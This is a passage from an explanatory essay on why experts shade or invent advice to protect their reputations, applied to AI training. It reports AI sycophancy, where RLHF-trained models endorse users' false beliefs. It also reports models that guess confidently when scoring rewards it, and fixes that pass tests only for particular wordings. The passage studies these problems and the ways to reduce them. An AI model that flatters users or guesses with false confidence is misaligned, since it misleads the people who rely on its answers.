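Judging only results could also work for AI systems, in tasks where a developer can observe those results. A developer who trains a model to write programs can have raters read the code, or can run it and score only whether it works. Raters who read the code may favour programs that look the way good programs usually look over unusual ones that work. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If raters scored that reasoning, training would probably favour reasoning that looks competent, even when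 it leaves out doubts. Scoring only the answer would let the model deliberate in something like privacy. Open-ended advice, however, has no separate result to score, so raters must judge what the system says.

### Making agreement less valuable

A firm might stop rewarding experts for their reputation, for example by giving them fixed pay or secure jobs. This works only if the experts have some other reason to be honest. If an analyst cares only about her reputation, she will shade her advice just as much when she cares about it slightly as when she cares about it a great deal.

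Suppose the retail analyst also dislikes lying, and would give up £5,000 to avoid it. When clients trust her, hiding the late payments raises her expected reputation by about 9.5 points. She will hide them if each point is worth £1,000 in future pay, but will be honest if a point is worth less than about £525. Once clients suspect that half of the analysts who find bad signs are hiding them, hiding the late payments raises her expected reputation by 21 points, and she will be honest only if a point is worth less than about £235. Restoring honesty therefore takes a larger cut in the value of reputation than preserving it does.

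In the crystal-ball experiment, about 30 per cent of reporters were mostly honest even when it cost them money, which is some evidence that such scruples exist. Fixed pay also removes the reward for doing research, as Prendergast pointed out. Job security does not remove the wish to be admired. The economic forecasters Lamont studied made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became established, which we would not expect if security made people candid.

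For AI systems, the reward is a number that developers can change directly. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest change to the reward that would stop RLHF from making a model more sycophantic. They subtract a fixed penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a user's false belief. The right penalty is

(1 ÷ *β*) × ln(*m*₁ ÷ *m*₀),

where *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(*βr*) among agreeing answers and *m*₀ is the average among correcting ones. If *m*₀ is already larger, no penalty is needed. In the earlier example about muscle turning into fat, with *β* at 2, these averages are 20.0 and 2.83, so the penalty is 0.98.

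| Answer | Before training | After ordinary RLHF | After RLHF with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat correction | 50% | 6% | 18% |
| Correction with an explanation | 20% | 19% | 52% |
| Hesitant agreement | 20% | 7% | 3% |
| Warm, confident agreement | 10% | 68% | 27% |
| Both agreeing answers together | 30% | 75% | 30% |

The penalty keeps the raters' useful preference for explained corrections over flat ones, and the trained model now gives an explained correction more than half the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that no other model that meets the condition is closer to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. But the condition is only that agreement should not increase, so a model that endorsed the error 30 per cent of the time before training still does so afterwards.

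To apply the penalty, a developer needs a program that detects when an answer endorses a false belief. This is hard because users often only hint at their beliefs, and an answer can support an error by mentioning only some of the facts. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. If the detector also flagged agreement with true beliefs, training would teach the model to contradict people who are right. Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all questions, since a separate one for each would take a lot of work and might not carry over to new questions.

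They did not train a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, which subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy when a system picked the highest-scoring of several answers. Neither study compared the smallest sufficient penalty with a cruder one to see how much each would reduce usefulness.

Developers can also change the examples a model learns from. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested this on Google's PaLM models, whose larger versions repeated users' opinions more often. The models also agreed with plainly wrong sums when the user did, though they could correct the same sums when no user had endorsed them. After further training on artificial examples, the models repeated users' opinions less often and stopped agreeing with users' wrong sums. The method worked best when the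 researchers first removed examples containing claims whose truth the model didn't know. That makes sense, because a model can't learn to put facts it doesn't know before the user's opinion.

The Meta study recommends recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing preference data, so that agreeable responses are preferred less often in conversations where the user needs correcting. Parikh's results suggest that, whichever data developers choose, training could fix the problem only for particular wordings. If a developer trained a model on requests that end in "right?", it would pass a test that used the same phrase but go on agreeing with users who said "maybe?". Parikh can't tell whether this happened to the newer models, because their developers don't publish the details of training. He recommends that testers change the wording of their tests with each new release.

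### Rewarding "I don't know"

An expert with no evidence faces a harder choice than one with unwelcome evidence, because admitting she has none makes her look incompetent. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) studies this problem with experts who know whether they are competent, and it adds the possibility that nobody can answer the question. For example, a company may ask a consultant whether a higher price would raise its revenue when its sales records can't show whether it would.

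Suppose half of consultants are competent, and the company's records contain the answers to 40 per cent of the questions it asks. Competent consultants find the answer whenever there is one and can tell when there isn't, while incompetent ones learn nothing. Before getting any advice, the company thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a higher price would increase its profits.

If everyone were honest, 30 of every 100 consultations would end with a competent consultant saying "I don't know" and 50 with an incompetent one saying it, so a consultant who said it would have a reputation of 38 per cent. A consultant with no evidence could instead recommend the higher price. He would have a 60 per cent chance of being right, and if he was, the company would be certain that he was competent, since only competent consultants would give answers. To keep consultants honest, the company would have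 to punish wrong answers severely.

Backus and Little argue that the company can't credibly do so. A competent consultant with an unanswerable question is in the same position as an incompetent one, so either might have guessed. The worst the company can conclude from a wrong answer is that the consultant didn't know, which leaves his reputation at 38 per cent, the same as if he had admitted it. Guessing therefore gives him an expected reputation of 75 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for honesty. Backus and Little prove that if experts care only about their reputation, checking their answers against the truth is never enough to make them admit ignorance.

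If the company can also find out whether its records could have answered the question, consultants who don't know the answer will now admit it. A competent one knows that the company will excuse him for saying so and will catch him if he answers anyway. An incompetent one who says "I don't know" has a 60 per cent chance that the question turns out to be unanswerable, which leaves his reputation at 50 per cent, and a 40 per cent chance that it was answerable, which exposes him as incompetent. His expected reputation is therefore 30 per cent. If he guesses, only a lucky guess on an answerable question can save him, and that happens just 24 per cent of the time, so he admits his ignorance too.

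Consultants are this honest only if enough of the questions are hard. If the records could answer half the questions, incompetent consultants would guess about one time in eight. The company also needs to check whether the answers are correct, or employ consultants who care at least a little about its decision. Otherwise a consultant who knows the answer gains nothing by giving it.

Other experts are the most likely to know whether a question was answerable. Backus and Little suggest that reviewers could judge whether a study was feasible without attempting it themselves, and that firms might have specialists who work on hard questions report to other specialists, instead of judging them by results alone. But reviewers have reputations too, and those who don't know whether a question was answerable may be just as unwilling to admit it.

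Tests of AI systems can create the same temptation. If a test gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a model raises its expected score by guessing even when it is only 10 per cent sure. If the test deducts a mark for each wrong answer, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50 per cent sure, and if it deducts three, only when the model is more than 75 per cent sure. A tester can fix these marks in advance, but the company could not do the same for its consultants, because its opinion of them has to follow from the evidence.

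A tester who writes the questions can include some that have no answer and see whether the model invents one. But if the deductions for wrong answers are severe, a model that is 70 per cent sure would leave the question blank, though many users would be glad of an answer that is right seven times in ten. And a test that excused "I don't know" only on unanswerable questions would penalize a model for admitting that it had never learned something.

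Human raters have no fixed scoring rule. In Renes and Visser's experiment, evaluators gave much higher ratings to committee members who claimed to be very confident. If the people who rate AI answers do the same, training on their choices will reward confident guesses even if the developer's tests do not.

### Asking a second expert

In Camara's work on critics, a second opinion can make the first expert more honest if one bad review alone would have kept audiences away. But *When Second Opinions Hurt* (Liu and Sanyal, 2011) describes a case where a second opinion leaves the person seeking advice worse off.

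A minister asks an economist whether to carry out a reform that is equally likely to succeed or fail. Half of economists always know whether it will succeed, the others have evidence that is right 60 per cent of the time, and each knows which kind he is. If the economist advises against the reform, the minister drops it and nobody learns whether it would have worked. If he recommends it, the result will show whether he was right. A less informed economist whose evidence favours the reform therefore recommends it only two-thirds of the time, and otherwise advises against it to avoid being proved wrong.

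Suppose the minister gets a second opinion after the reform has begun. It is always unfavourable if the reform would fail, and favourable half the time if it would succeed. If she cancels whenever it is unfavourable, she never learns whether the economist or the second opinion was wrong. A mistaken recommendation then leaves the economist with a reputation of 43 per cent instead of zero. A weak economist with favourable evidence therefore recommends the reform about 96 per cent of the time.

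The weak economist has become more honest, but the minister may be worse off. While weak economists kept quiet, a recommendation was a sign of a good adviser, and 84 per cent of recommended reforms would have succeeded, compared with 80 per cent now. She also pays to start more reforms and cancels half of the good ones. Liu and Sanyal find that she loses overall when weak experts have poor evidence and the second opinion is reliable enough for her to act on but not reliable enough to make up for the damage.

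She might do better to promise in advance to ignore the second opinion, but she would be tempted to break the promise once she had heard it. Liu and Sanyal suggest that she publicly hand the decision to somebody with different preferences, who would presumably be less inclined to cancel the reform. If the result of the reform came out whatever she decided, the second opinion would not affect the economist's advice, and she could safely listen to it.

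A user can consult a second AI system quickly and cheaply, without telling the first. How much this helps depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose each endorses a user's false belief 30 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will endorse it only 9 per cent of the time. If they learned from similar raters and go wrong on the same questions, both could endorse it as often as 30 per cent of the time, and the user would mistake their agreement for confirmation.

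A second AI system's opinion is less useful if the user tells both systems what he thinks, because both may simply agree with him. If he pastes in the first system's answer and asks whether it is right, the second may simply agree with that answer. It is better to ask both the same neutral question and compare their answers. If the answers differ, he may favor the one he already agrees with, since people tend to think an AI system is more competent when it shares their opinion. Before choosing, he could ask each system for the best evidence against its own answer.
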